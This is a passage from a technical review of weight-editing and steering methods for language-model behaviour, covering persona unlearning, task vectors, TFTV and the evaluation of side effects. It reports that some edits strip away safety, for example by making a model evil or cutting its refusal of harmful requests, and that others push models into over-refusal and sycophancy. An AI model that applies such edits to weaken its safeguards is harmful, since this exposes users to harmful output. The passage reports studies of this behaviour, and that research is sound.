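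Papers on detoxification typically measure toxicity, fluency and performance on a few tests of ability. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 papers on methods that need no gradient-based training and found that few had looked at other side effects. They then tested several of these methods on four models, measuring safety, truthfulness, social bias, usefulness and unnecessary refusals. They describe ProFS but left weight edits like it out of the experiments because they considered filtering toxic content outside their focus on safety.

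The results still give good reasons to test ProFS and Model Surgery more widely. Prompts improved safety but often caused other problems. One prompt raised Mistral 7B's refusal rate from 68% to 100% on the test's harmful requests, but also from 9% to 100% on harmless requests designed to sound dangerous.

Methods that edit activations improved truthfulness or reduced bias more than methods that change the output probabilities, but they usually affected usefulness more. Their settings also did not transfer reliably between models. One method for reducing bias helped Mistral 7B somewhat on the bias test. With the same settings, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 91% to 7%, and its score for answering ordinary questions fell from 7.5 to 1.0.

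Si and colleagues also tried eight combinations of a prompt, an activation edit and an output method on Llama 2 7B. None improved safety, truthfulness and bias together without side effects. So a toxicity score of 5 after a weight edit doesn't show whether the model has become more biased or begun to refuse harmless questions.

### Editing a personality on one topic

*Editing Personality For Large Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a personality-editing task modelled on editing facts. Each item in its dataset, PersonalityEdit, combines a topic, a target trait and an opinion to express. For example, when asked about the French town of Arras, a model edited to be extraverted should recommend a visit for the history and culture, while one edited to be neurotic should reply that even beautiful places don't always bring happiness. The edit should leave the model's opinions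 on all other topics unchanged.

The dataset covers 2,000 topics and three traits: extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. GPT-4 wrote the opinions, and Mao and colleagues filtered them using manual checks and a classifier. They tried four methods, three of which came from work on changing facts or opinions:

- MEND trains a hypernetwork that turns the gradient from one example into a change to the weights.
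- SERAC leaves the original weights alone and sends relevant questions to a small extra model.
- IKE puts examples of the desired answers in the prompt.
- A plain prompt describes the desired behaviour.

MEND is thus the only one of these methods that changes the model's own weights. Mao and colleagues tested it on the chat version of Llama 2 7B and discarded the incoherent answers. A classifier recognised the target trait in 30% of the remaining answers, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing among three traits. The plain prompt reached 69% and IKE 72%. SERAC's answers were so broken that Mao and colleagues did not score them.

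SERAC and MEND did better than both prompting methods on another set of scores, which measured the probability the edited model assigned to opinions written by GPT-4. They also affected other topics much less. But a model can assign a high probability to a good answer and still fail to write one itself. This matters less for fact edits, which often have to produce only a name or a date. Expressing a personality takes several fluent sentences, so any evaluation of it should include text the edited model writes.

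The task also mixes personality with opinion. In the Arras example, the neurotic answer differs in manner but is also gloomier about the town. Mao and colleagues used narrower facets, such as anxiety and excitement-seeking, to avoid reducing traits to positive and negative feelings, but an editing method could still score well on such items by making the model dislike the topic.

### Adapters for the Big Five

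A less delicate approach can work for a trait that should show on every topic. In 2026, researchers trained low-rank adapters (LoRAs) for the Big Five personality traits, mainly on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used ten adapters, one to raise and one to lower each trait. An adapter adds a small change $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix $W$, and training restricts $\Delta W$ to a simple, low-rank form that takes little storage.

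The method was the same for every trait. A short text described a character that is high or low in one trait and does not vary in the other four. A stronger model used this description to write preferred and rejected answers, and the researchers trained the adapter on them with DPO. They then trained it further on conversations in which the model reflected on its own character. Having the stronger model write both answers gave cleaner opposites than taking the rejected answer from Llama.

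An operator can scale the adapters and add them together:

$$W' = W + \sum_i s_i\,\Delta W_i.$$

A larger $s_i$ strengthens a trait, and a negative $s_i$ reverses it. For example, subtracting the adapter for high neuroticism from Gemma 3 27B had much the same effect as adding the one for low neuroticism. Both reduced the frustration the model expresses when given an unsolvable problem. Combining an adapter for low conscientiousness with one for high extraversion changed each of these two traits about as much as that trait's adapter did alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

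Each adapter moved its own trait the most but also affected others. In Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge scores were much more likely to fall once the total strength of five combined adapters exceeded about 2, while larger models tolerated more. A control adapter made from a description that asked for no change in any trait had nearly as much effect as the high-agreeableness adapter on how often the model apologised for mistakes it had not made. A before-and-after comparison can therefore make effects of the training recipe look like effects of the trait.

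Some side effects involved safety. Lowering agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests, perhaps because the description of agreeableness included concern for others as well as compliance. Raising agreeableness protected the model against jailbreaks but made it refuse more harmless requests. Raising agreeableness and conscientiousness together kept most of the protection with few extra refusals.

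An adapter's effect can also last longer than an instruction's. Over 15-turn conversations, a system prompt asking for less openness gradually lost its effect, while the adapter's stayed roughly constant. The experiment used only 20 conversations per method, and the researchers did not match the methods for strength.

### Why a projection suits toxicity better than personality

Reversing the sign of $v$ doesn't change the projection, just as it doesn't change ablation of the activations. If $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ represented extraversion, the extraverted vector $(1, 2)$ and the introverted vector $(-1, -2)$ would both have a component of zero along $v$ after the projection. Applied to personality, ProFS would therefore weaken the difference between the two poles without moving the model towards either.

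If a model loses the distinction between toxic and civil text, the result is close to what the developer wants, because civility is mostly the absence of abuse. Toxicity directions are also few and easy to recognise from the swear words they make more likely, whereas no similar vocabulary identifies conscientiousness. Losing the distinction is a problem for politics, as it is for personality, because a model that cannot distinguish left-wing from right-wing arguments would be a poor tool for simulating voters or explaining a debate.

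Personality therefore needs an edit that can raise or lower a trait, such as an adapter or Model Surgery. Mao and colleagues also require that editing personality on one topic leave other topics unchanged. Detoxification doesn't have this difficulty, because a detoxified model should be civil about everything. The Big Five adapters aren't limited to one topic, so an adapter that makes the model gloomier about Arras will probably make it gloomier about Coldplay too.

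### Removing one persona and keeping its opposite

Developers would rather remove some personalities entirely. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to make five personalities (sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil) hard to bring out, even when a prompt explicitly asks for them. They change the weights because anyone who runs an open model can delete its system prompt or switch off activation steering. The edited model may still be able to describe an impolite person, but it should no longer act like one.

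Their method, PACE, avoids the main drawback of a projection by pairing each persona with a desirable counterpart, such as respectful for impolite. The original model answers the same questions as each of them, and the average difference in activations gives a persona direction. Training then uses prompts that request the unwanted persona. Let $s^t$ be the activation's component along this direction just before the model answers such a prompt, and $s^c$ the original model's component when the prompt requests the counterpart. PACE reduces

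$$L = \max(0,\; s^t - s^c + m) + \lambda\left(1 - \cos(h^t_\perp, h^c_\perp)\right),$$

where $h^t_\perp$ and $h^c_\perp$ are the parts of the two activations perpendicular to the persona direction, and $m$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The first term pushes the unwanted persona down until it is a margin $m$ below the counterpart, and then stops. The second keeps the rest of the activation close to one that leads to a sensible answer. On Gemma 4 12B, one test with the sycophantic persona reached a forgetting score of 59 out of 100 with both terms, but only 18 with the first alone and 15 with the second alone.

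The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's scores out of 100 before and after the edit, on new questions and newly worded instructions. A forgetting score of 100 means an LLM judge detected no trace of the persona.

| Persona | Forgetting | Response quality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 → 100.0 | 70.2 → 93.0 | 68.7 → 65.8 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 → 93.6 | 65.0 → 56.5 | 68.7 → 63.9 |
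| Impolite | 3.7 → 100.0 | 74.1 → 93.2 | 68.7 → 63.8 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 → 100.0 | 73.5 → 91.9 | 68.7 → 64.3 |

The increases in response quality are partly due to the test's design. Half of the rated answers come from prompts that request the unwanted persona, and a flattering or rude answer is likely to be less complete or relevant than a normal one. The edits do reduce general ability, by up to 5.7 points across the three models that Li and colleagues edited in full.

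A broken model can easily appear to have forgotten a persona. In an early test, gradient ascent, which trains a model away from given answers, reached a forgetting score of 74 for the impolite persona, but the model's response quality was 1.1 out of 100, and the judge could make sense of only 19 of its 250 answers. Another method, negative preference optimization, made the model much less likely to reproduce its old impolite answers, but its new answers were just as rude.

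The impolite persona is the closest to toxicity, and its removal was the most robust. In Llama 3.1 8B, it stayed suppressed in Chinese, French, Spanish and German, although the training data were in English. When another model made five attempts per question to bring the persona back, the forgetting score stayed at 100. The same attack lowered the score from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination. These two traits may be harder to capture with a single direction because they depend on what the user believes and what is true, whereas rudeness is easy to recognise in almost any answer.

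## Weight edits that work for any trait

Several kinds of weight edit assume nothing about the trait they change. With the right input, the same calculation could make a model more right-wing, more civil or more talkative. Some methods need a separate edit for every situation the model might face, some need one or two fine-tuned copies of the model, and the most recent need only a steering vector and some average activations.

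### Treating a behaviour as a fact

A fact edit replaces one association with another, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) use existing fact editors to change behaviour, which they call Behavior Editing. They treat a situation as the subject and what the model would do in it as the associated "fact". In one scenario, a student discusses a group project with the other members. The good action is to credit their work, and the bad one is to exaggerate the student's own contribution. An edit switches the model from one action to the other. A variant changes the model's moral judgement of an action instead.

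Huang and colleagues assembled BehaviorBench, a set of 1,001 moral scenarios from ten datasets, and compared three editing methods. Two of them, ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning, change a model's weights, and these steered open models effectively toward both good and bad behaviour. The third puts the new behaviour in the prompt, and its results varied more. On commercial models, it was much better at producing good behaviour than bad, and bad edits generally worked less well on newer models.

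Huang and colleagues' definition requires an edit to leave the model's answers to all other questions unchanged, but single edits also shifted the share of morally correct answers in other scenarios. They present this as a way to change a model's overall morality, although it is an unwanted side effect for anyone who wants to control one trait. The moral labels are also debatable. In one scenario, a doctor's refusal to end a dying patient's life at the family's request counts as the good action, so a higher score there means a more conservative position on euthanasia.

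The checks for side effects are weak. Llama 3 8B scored almost the same after the edit on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, but one was GSM8K, where the unedited model scored 99.6%. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) reports only 77.1% for the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and colleagues' version of GSM8K was probably too easy, or scored too leniently, to reveal much damage.

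In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tested whether edits to a model's moral judgements still hold when the prompt is reworded. Their dataset has over 1,200 edits based on four ethical theories. One edit changes the model's judgement of cheating on an exam from "dishonesty" to "creativity". Ripa and Davies reworded either the action ("committing academic dishonesty") or the verb that links it to the judgement ("showcases" in place of "demonstrates"). The table gives the scores for GPT-2 XL. A score of 1 means the new judgement was always the model's top prediction.

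| Method | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| LoRA adapter | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

ROME ties each edit to the last token of the action phrase, and a reworded phrase usually doesn't contain that token. This works for facts about the Eiffel Tower, which has few other names, but people can describe cheating in many ways. Even a successful edit only changes which word follows a phrase, so a model that associates cheating with creativity may still refuse to help anyone cheat.

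Fact-editing methods need a list of cases for each new trait, with the current and desired answer to each. To move a model politically to the right, someone would have to write edits about tax, immigration, policing and other issues, and hope that they carry over to questions outside the list. These methods also have no strength setting for making the model slightly or very conservative.

### Subtracting one model from another

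A task vector represents a whole behaviour instead of a single case. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a model on examples of the behaviour and subtract the original weights:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\tau.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this gives back the fine-tuned model. A value of 0.5 moves the weights halfway there, and a negative value moves them in the opposite direction. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues first made it more toxic by training it on the most toxic comments in the Civil Comments dataset, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model's weights. They used Detoxify to classify 1,000 outputs from each version.

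| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on civil comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained away from toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

A random vector of the same size changed nothing, so the vector's direction matters. The advantage over training on civil comments is less certain, since the difference is 8 toxic outputs against 18. Gradient ascent, in the last row, broke the model, as it did when researchers used it to remove the impolite persona.

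A model fine-tuned on abusive comments also learns other things, such as how people write short, informal posts, and subtracting the vector removes some of that too. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues found that subtracting a whole toxicity vector lowered performance on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. They therefore compare it with task vectors for other behaviours. For each weight matrix, they find the output directions that all the vectors affect, and split the toxicity vector into a part along those directions and a remainder unique to it. Subtracting only the remainder reduced toxicity on the ToxiGen benchmark by 47% and preserved general performance.

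The shared part of a vector depends on which other vectors it is compared with, so a new trait needs its own fine-tuned model and a sensible set of other vectors to compare against. Separating the shared and unique parts also requires vectors that affect only some output directions, as LoRA adapters do. If each fine-tune changes a matrix in every direction, every direction is shared and there is nothing unique to subtract.

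#### One vector for several levels of a behaviour

In *MEAV*, Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2026) compute the same difference for models trained on preferences and call it an alignment vector. For the 2024 preprint, *Inference time LLM alignment in single and multidomain preference spectrum*, they trained Mistral 7B to prefer expert medical answers to generic ones, and generic answers to avoiding the question. They then varied $\lambda$ and recorded which of three prewritten answers was most probable under the model.

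| $\lambda$ | Expert | Generic | Avoids the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 0 (original model) | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| −0.7 | 26% | 44% | 30% |
| −1.2 | 3% | 13% | 84% |

One training run thus covered the whole range, including behaviour that the training discouraged. But the vector also affected answers outside medicine. At −1.2, the model preferred to avoid 77% of financial questions and 74% of legal ones. A political vector trained on tax could easily shift the model's answers on other issues too, as fine-tuning does.

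Reversing the sign also worked less well for safety. A vector trained on PKU-SafeRLHF raised the preference for safe answers from 53% to 93% at $\lambda = 1$, but negative values had inconsistent effects and never made the model fully unsafe. Shahriar and colleagues suggest this is because the data have no graded levels of safety.

The researchers also looked for settings that would produce a different behaviour in each domain, such as expert legal answers but no medical ones. They found settings for 22 of the 27 combinations, although the desired behaviour, while the most common, often made up only 40% to 60% of the answers. They describe the method as 12 times faster than retraining, because the search took 155 hours and 27 training runs would take 1,944. This comparison leaves out the time to train the three vectors. If each takes as long as one of the 27 runs, the method is only about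 five times faster, and training directly would be faster for anyone who needs only one combination.

#### Subtracting two opposed models

Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger proposed contrastive weight steering in 2025. It uses two fine-tuned copies, one trained on answers that show the trait and one on answers that show its opposite:

$$w = \theta_+ - \theta_-.$$

Suppose the first training run changes the weights by $t + c$ and the second by $-t + c$, where $t$ is the change from learning the trait and $c$ is the change from whatever the model learns in both runs, such as the length and format of answers. An ordinary task vector from the first run would be $t + c$. Subtracting the second change from the first cancels $c$, so the contrastive vector is $2t$. As with contrast data for activations, any confound that differs between the two sides remains.

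The procedure is the same for every trait, and the model can write its own training answers when given opposite instructions. Each trait requires two training runs. The remaining methods avoid training by starting from a steering vector.

### Rescaling what the model already writes

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, compute a unit vector $\hat r$ from the average difference between a model's activations with and without a system prompt for some style, such as pessimism. They then change every matrix $W$ that writes into the residual stream:

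$$W' = W \pm \alpha\,\hat r\hat r^\top W.$$

For an input $h$, the term $\hat r\hat r^\top W h$ is the part of the matrix's output that lies along $\hat r$. The plus sign multiplies this part by $1 + \alpha$. The minus sign with $\alpha = 1$ removes it, which is the ProFS projection for a single direction. The plus sign can also weaken the style. With $\alpha = 1.2$, a component of 2 along the pessimistic direction grows to 4.4, but a component of −2 becomes −4.4, which is further from pessimism.

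To add a new style, the researchers only need to write a system prompt, run it on 10,000 harmless instructions, and search for the best layer and strength. Across eight styles, including happy, sad, concise and poetic, tuning the strength for each style raised the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that matched the requested style from 45% at $\alpha = 1$ to 95%.

In Xu and Sheng's tests, system prompts followed single styles more closely than their weight edit did, scoring 99%, and had a higher average quality score (7.62 out of 10, against 7.13). This contradicts their claim that the edit follows styles much more closely than system prompts do. The edit did better in the mixed-style test, where 95% of its answers were both pessimistic and poetic, compared with 75% for a prompt. It failed to produce detailed characters, such as a botanist who specialises in subtropical orchids. It also raised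 Llama 3 8B's average toxicity score from 0.11 to 0.16, which Xu and Sheng attribute mainly to gloomy styles.

#### A different factor for each component

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, set the size of the edit separately for each attention head and each MLP neuron. Let $W_i$ be the weights with which component $i$ writes to the residual stream, $\mu_i$ its average input and $\hat v$ the steering vector for that block, scaled to length 1. The edit is

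$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,\hat v\,\hat k_i^\top, \qquad \hat k_i = \frac{W_i^\top \hat v}{\lVert W_i^\top \hat v\rVert}.$$

The three factors answer separate questions:

- **What the edit writes.** It should change the output only along the trait direction, which forces it to write along $\hat v$.
- **Which inputs trigger it.** The choice of $\hat k_i$ makes the edit's effect vary from input to input in step with what the component already writes along $\hat v$.
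- **How large it is.** This depends on $g_i$, the cosine similarity between $\hat v$ and the component's output for its average input, $W_i\mu_i$.

To turn these similarities into sizes, Sun, Yan and colleagues maximise

$$\sum_i g_i\lambda_i - \rho\sum_i\left(\eta|\lambda_i| + \frac{1-\eta}{2}\lambda_i^2\right).$$

The first sum rewards large edits to components that already affect the trait, and the second penalises editing too many components or editing any of them too much. Setting the derivative to zero for each component gives

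$$\lambda_i = \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \rho\eta,\; 0)}{\rho(1-\eta)}.$$

A component with a similarity below $\rho\eta$ gets no edit at all. Substituting $\hat k_i$ into the edit shows how close the method is to Xu and Sheng's:

$$\Delta W_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lVert W_i^\top \hat v\rVert}\;\hat v\hat v^\top W_i.$$

This method uses the same rescaling but chooses a factor for each component. Components that usually write towards the trait get a positive factor, and those that usually write against it get a negative one, so the edit doesn't accidentally strengthen the opposite pole.

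Sun, Yan and colleagues tested the method on resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and shorter reasoning. At equal performance on other tasks, it beat the best activation-steering method by 17.2%, 9.8% and 12.2% respectively. The edits for safety and truthfulness were mostly to a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over MLP neurons in many layers. They searched for the best settings separately for each trait, with different penalties for heads and neurons. The formula therefore carries over to a new trait, but the settings need tuning again.

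### Training-free task vectors

Rescaling has no effect on a module whose output has no component along the trait direction. Perin and colleagues' training-free task vectors (TFTV) instead add a shift along that direction, regardless of the module's original output.

Let $W$ be the output matrix of an attention block, $\mu$ its average input over the contrast data, and $\bar s$ the steering vector at the block's output, scaled to length 1. The edit has the form $\bar s q^\top$ for some vector $q$. For an input $h$, it adds

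$$\bar s q^\top h = (q\cdot h)\,\bar s,$$

so it can only move the output along $\bar s$, and $q$ determines how far and in which direction. To choose $q$, Perin and colleagues use the singular value decomposition,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

This describes $W$ as a set of channels. Channel $i$ measures the input along $v_i$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_i$ and writes it along $u_i$. The $v_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. TFTV keeps the input directions and the multipliers, but makes every channel write along $\bar s$. Only the sign of each channel remains to be chosen, and TFTV takes it from the average input:

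$$q = \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(\mu\cdot v_i)\,\sigma_i v_i, \qquad W' = W + \alpha\,\bar s q^\top.$$

Of all the possible combinations of signs, this one gives the largest push towards the trait for the average input. Three properties follow.

**The edit is as large as the original matrix.** The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For $\bar s q^\top$ it equals $\lVert\bar s\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert = \lVert q\rVert$. Since the $v_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and the signs disappear when squared,

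$$\lVert q\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \sigma_i^2} = \lVert W\rVert_F.$$

A strength of 0.04 therefore means an edit 4% as large as the matrix, in any layer and for any trait.

**The average input moves towards the trait.** Applying the edit to $\mu$ gives

$$\bar s q^\top\mu = \Big(\sum_i \sigma_i\,|\mu\cdot v_i|\Big)\bar s.$$

No term in the sum can be negative, so the push is never away from the trait. It is zero only if $W$ maps the average input to zero.

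**Edits add up like steering vectors.** As long as $\mu$ stays the same, $q$ does not depend on the trait, so

$$\beta\,\bar s_1 q^\top + \gamma\,\bar s_2 q^\top = (\beta\bar s_1 + \gamma\bar s_2)\,q^\top.$$

Adding two edits has the same effect as making one edit from the combined direction, and a negative coefficient reverses a trait. In practice, Perin and colleagues estimate $\mu$ from each trait's own data, so $\mu$ differs between traits and the equation holds only approximately.

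#### A worked example

Take $W = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, an average input of $\mu = (1, -2)$ and a trait direction of $\bar s = (0.6, 0.8)$. The channels of $W$ are the two coordinates, with multipliers 3 and 1. The average input is positive in the first coordinate and negative in the second, so $q = (3, -1)$ and the edit is

$$\bar s q^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\times 3 & 0.6\times(-1)\\ 0.8\times 3 & 0.8\times(-1)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.8&-0.6\\2.4&-0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

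Its squared entries add up to $3.24 + 0.36 + 5.76 + 0.64 = 10$, the same total as for $W$, $9 + 1 = 10$. It maps the average input to $(1.8 + 1.2,\; 2.4 + 1.6) = (3, 4)$, which is 5 times the trait direction. A strength of 0.04 changes the module's output for that input from $(3, -2)$ to $(3.12, -1.84)$.

Steer2Edit, by contrast, would make a small edit to this matrix or none, because the original output $(3, -2)$ has a cosine similarity of only 0.06 with the trait direction.

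The guarantee holds only for the average input. When $h = (0, 1)$, for example, $q\cdot h$ is $-1$, so the edit pushes away from the trait. How often this happens in a real model depends on how much its inputs vary around their average, so only tests can show whether the edit works.

#### What a new trait requires

TFTV needs the same contrast data as the persona-vectors recipe, including the judge's filter. Running the model on the answers that pass the filter gives both $\bar s$ and $\mu$, and the method needs no training.

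Someone still has to choose which layers to edit and how strongly. For Llama 3.1 8B, Perin and colleagues edited layers 14 to 19 for evil and sycophancy and layers 13 to 29 for hallucination, based on where steering vectors had worked best in earlier research. They tried five strengths for each trait and chose values between 0.03 and 0.05. Editing MLP blocks gave weaker control and less coherent text than editing attention blocks alone.

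### How TFTV compares with the other methods

Perin and colleagues tested TFTV on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using three traits from the persona-vectors research: evil, hallucination and sycophancy. They compared it with activation steering, Steer2Edit, ordinary task vectors and contrastive weight steering. GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers for each trait from 0 to 100. For each method, they report the setting with the highest trait score among those with a coherence score of at least 70.

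#### Adding a trait

Each cell gives the trait score, MMLU and GSM8K, in that order, rounded to whole numbers. The last two methods require fine-tuning.

| Model and trait | Unedited | Steering | Steer2Edit | TFTV | Task vector | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0 / 68 / 77 | 14 / 67 / 76 | 27 / 63 / 75 | 63 / 68 / 76 | 96 / 65 / 60 | 91 / 68 / 74 |
| Llama, hallucination | 17 / 68 / 77 | 62 / 67 / 73 | 89 / 64 / 76 | 99 / 68 / 73 | 95 / 66 / 76 | 99 / 63 / 36 |
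| Llama, sycophancy | 4 / 68 / 77 | 64 / 67 / 75 | 81 / 63 / 74 | 95 / 68 / 75 | 90 / 66 / 76 | 87 / 68 / 77 |
| Qwen, evil | 0 / 72 / 79 | 9 / 72 / 78 | 5 / 64 / 54 | 62 / 72 / 79 | 74 / 72 / 74 | 66 / 72 / 77 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 11 / 72 / 79 | 89 / 72 / 72 | 94 / 63 / 77 | 100 / 71 / 74 | 74 / 71 / 80 | 100 / 71 / 64 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4 / 72 / 79 | 90 / 72 / 76 | 50 / 65 / 72 | 90 / 72 / 77 | 60 / 72 / 78 | 91 / 72 / 64 |

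Of the three training-free methods, TFTV produced the strongest trait in every row but the last, where steering scored 0.7 points higher. Fine-tuning was clearly better at making the models evil, particularly Llama. Incoherence may have limited TFTV on that trait, because its evil answers scored 70.6 for coherence in Llama and 70.9 in Qwen, barely above the minimum.

TFTV's advantage over steering is surprising, since both methods start from the same kind of vector. The advantage persisted when Perin and colleagues applied both at the same point in a single layer. They attribute it to putting the intervention in the weights, but an operator could get exactly the same result without changing the weights, by adding $\alpha(q\cdot h)\,\bar s$ to the module's output as the model runs. The gain must therefore come from how the added vector varies with the input, or from details such as which tokens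 it affects.

#### Subtracting a trait

Perin and colleagues also ran the opposite test, reversing the sign of each edit and using system prompts that explicitly asked for the trait. In this test, a good edit has a low first number.

| Model and trait | Unedited | Steering | Steer2Edit | TFTV | Task vector | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95 / 68 / 77 | 59 / 69 / 75 | 0 / 64 / 77 | 0 / 68 / 77 | 9 / 68 / 76 | 2 / 68 / 77 |
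| Llama, hallucination | 98 / 68 / 77 | 79 / 67 / 77 | 5 / 64 / 75 | 2 / 68 / 79 | 26 / 67 / 76 | 3 / 64 / 0 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92 / 68 / 77 | 54 / 68 / 76 | 5 / 62 / 73 | 15 / 68 / 77 | 32 / 67 / 77 | 25 / 68 / 78 |
| Qwen, evil | 70 / 72 / 79 | 13 / 72 / 78 | 0 / 70 / 76 | 0 / 72 / 78 | 24 / 72 / 80 | 0 / 71 / 16 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 80 / 72 / 79 | 39 / 71 / 74 | 34 / 24 / 1 | 0 / 70 / 73 | 34 / 72 / 77 | 0 / 71 / 75 |
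| Qwen, sycophancy | 65 / 72 / 79 | 11 / 71 / 76 | 4 / 69 / 73 | 3 / 72 / 79 | 10 / 72 / 80 | 6 / 71 / 80 |

Steer2Edit suppressed sycophancy in Llama better than TFTV did, and it suppressed evil slightly better in both Llama and Qwen. However, it usually lowered MMLU scores by several points, and using it against hallucination reduced Qwen's score to 24%, about what guessing would produce.

A single test of utility can miss damage from the contrastive edits. Subtracting the hallucination vector left Llama with 64% on MMLU but only 0.3% on GSM8K. Subtracting the evil vector cut Qwen's GSM8K score from 79% to 16% but hardly changed its MMLU score. The strength of the edits may be partly responsible. Perin and colleagues multiplied the contrastive vectors by between 4 and 18, choosing the multiplier that worked best for adding the trait, and did not tune it again for subtraction. But the largest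 multiplier, used for hallucination in Qwen, caused no such collapse.

#### Combining traits

Perin and colleagues also added the edits together to suppress two or all three traits at once. The table shows the results for all three.

| Model and method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, steering | 17.1 | 56.2 | 28.3 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Llama, Steer2Edit | 0.5 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 39.3 | 32.3 |
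| Llama, TFTV | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 68.4 | 79.2 |
| Llama, task vectors | 0.3 | 44.7 | 6.2 | 59.6 | 32.9 |
| Llama, contrastive | 0.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 61.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen, steering | 1.2 | 29.2 | 3.3 | 70.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen, Steer2Edit | 2.1 | 36.5 | 10.7 | 49.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen, TFTV | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 69.7 | 69.6 |
| Qwen, task vectors | 3.2 | 31.8 | 6.5 | 71.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen, contrastive | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.8 | 70.4 | 60.5 |

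TFTV did best overall, but in Qwen, task vectors kept more of the model's maths ability, and the contrastive edit suppressed hallucination slightly better. The combined TFTV edit also lowered the coherence score of Llama's answers to the sycophancy prompts from 89 to 61, below the minimum of 70 that Perin and colleagues required for single edits.

The edits combine well partly because they are not very specific. Subtracting only hallucination with TFTV reduced evil in Llama from 95 to 26 and sycophancy from 92 to 51. In Qwen, it reduced evil from 70 to 0.02, a larger reduction than the evil edit achieved. The traits may have something in common. The edits could also make the model less willing to adopt any bad character a prompt describes, or any character at all, because all three vectors come from contrasting instructions to show a trait with instructions to suppress it, and the suppression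 test again asks for the trait in a system prompt. Asking the edited model to play a harmless character, such as a cheerful tour guide, would help distinguish these possibilities.

#### Other traits and the missing axes

TFTV also raised each of the three traits to between 69 and 96 in two other models, Gemma 4 E2B and the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3. In Llama and Qwen, it raised two traits closer to ordinary personality, humour and optimism. Humour rose from almost 0 to 79 in Llama and 88 in Qwen. Optimism had little room to rise because both models were already very optimistic, but it went from 81 to 97 in Llama and from 83 to 99 in Qwen. MMLU and GSM8K scores changed by less than one point in all four cases.

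Perin and colleagues did not test political leaning or the Big Five, and they did not use a standard toxicity test such as RealToxicityPrompts or ToxiGen. The evil trait is not a substitute for toxicity, since harmful answers can be polite.

Their only political test measures whether a model agrees with the user's political opinions, so it tests sycophancy rather than the model's own political leaning. TFTV transferred worst on this test. Adding sycophancy slightly lowered agreement in both models, from 83.5% to 82.7% in Llama and from 80.1% to 78.4% in Qwen. Subtracting it lowered agreement to 75.3% in Llama but had almost no effect in Qwen. On questions about philosophy and language research, both edits moved both models in the intended direction.

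## Setting the strength and checking for side effects

If the steering strength is too low, the model's behaviour hardly changes, and if it is too high, the text falls apart. The right number differs between models even when the method is the same. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, used difference-of-means vectors at strengths of up to 2 in Llama 3.1 8B, 3 in Gemma 2 9B and 4 in Qwen3 8B, because models break down at different points. A new axis or model therefore needs a new search, which usually takes the form of a sweep:

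1. Choose a measure of utility and the lowest acceptable score, called the floor, before looking at any results.
2. Run the model unsteered and at a range of strengths, on prompts set aside for this purpose.
3. Plot the target score, such as the share of right-leaning answers, against utility, with one point per strength.
4. Take the strength with the highest target score among those above the floor.
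5. Report the results on new prompts.

Someone who sees the curve before setting the floor can choose one that favours their own method. The new prompts are needed because the best-scoring of a dozen strengths probably scored well partly by luck.

Perin and colleagues required a coherence score of at least 70 out of 100 for TFTV. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) instead compared the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions with and without steering. It measured the difference by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ, and discarded any combination of layer and strength with an average above 0.1. This check works unchanged for any axis because it does not involve the target behaviour. But it covers only the first token of each answer, so it could miss damage that builds up as the model writes.

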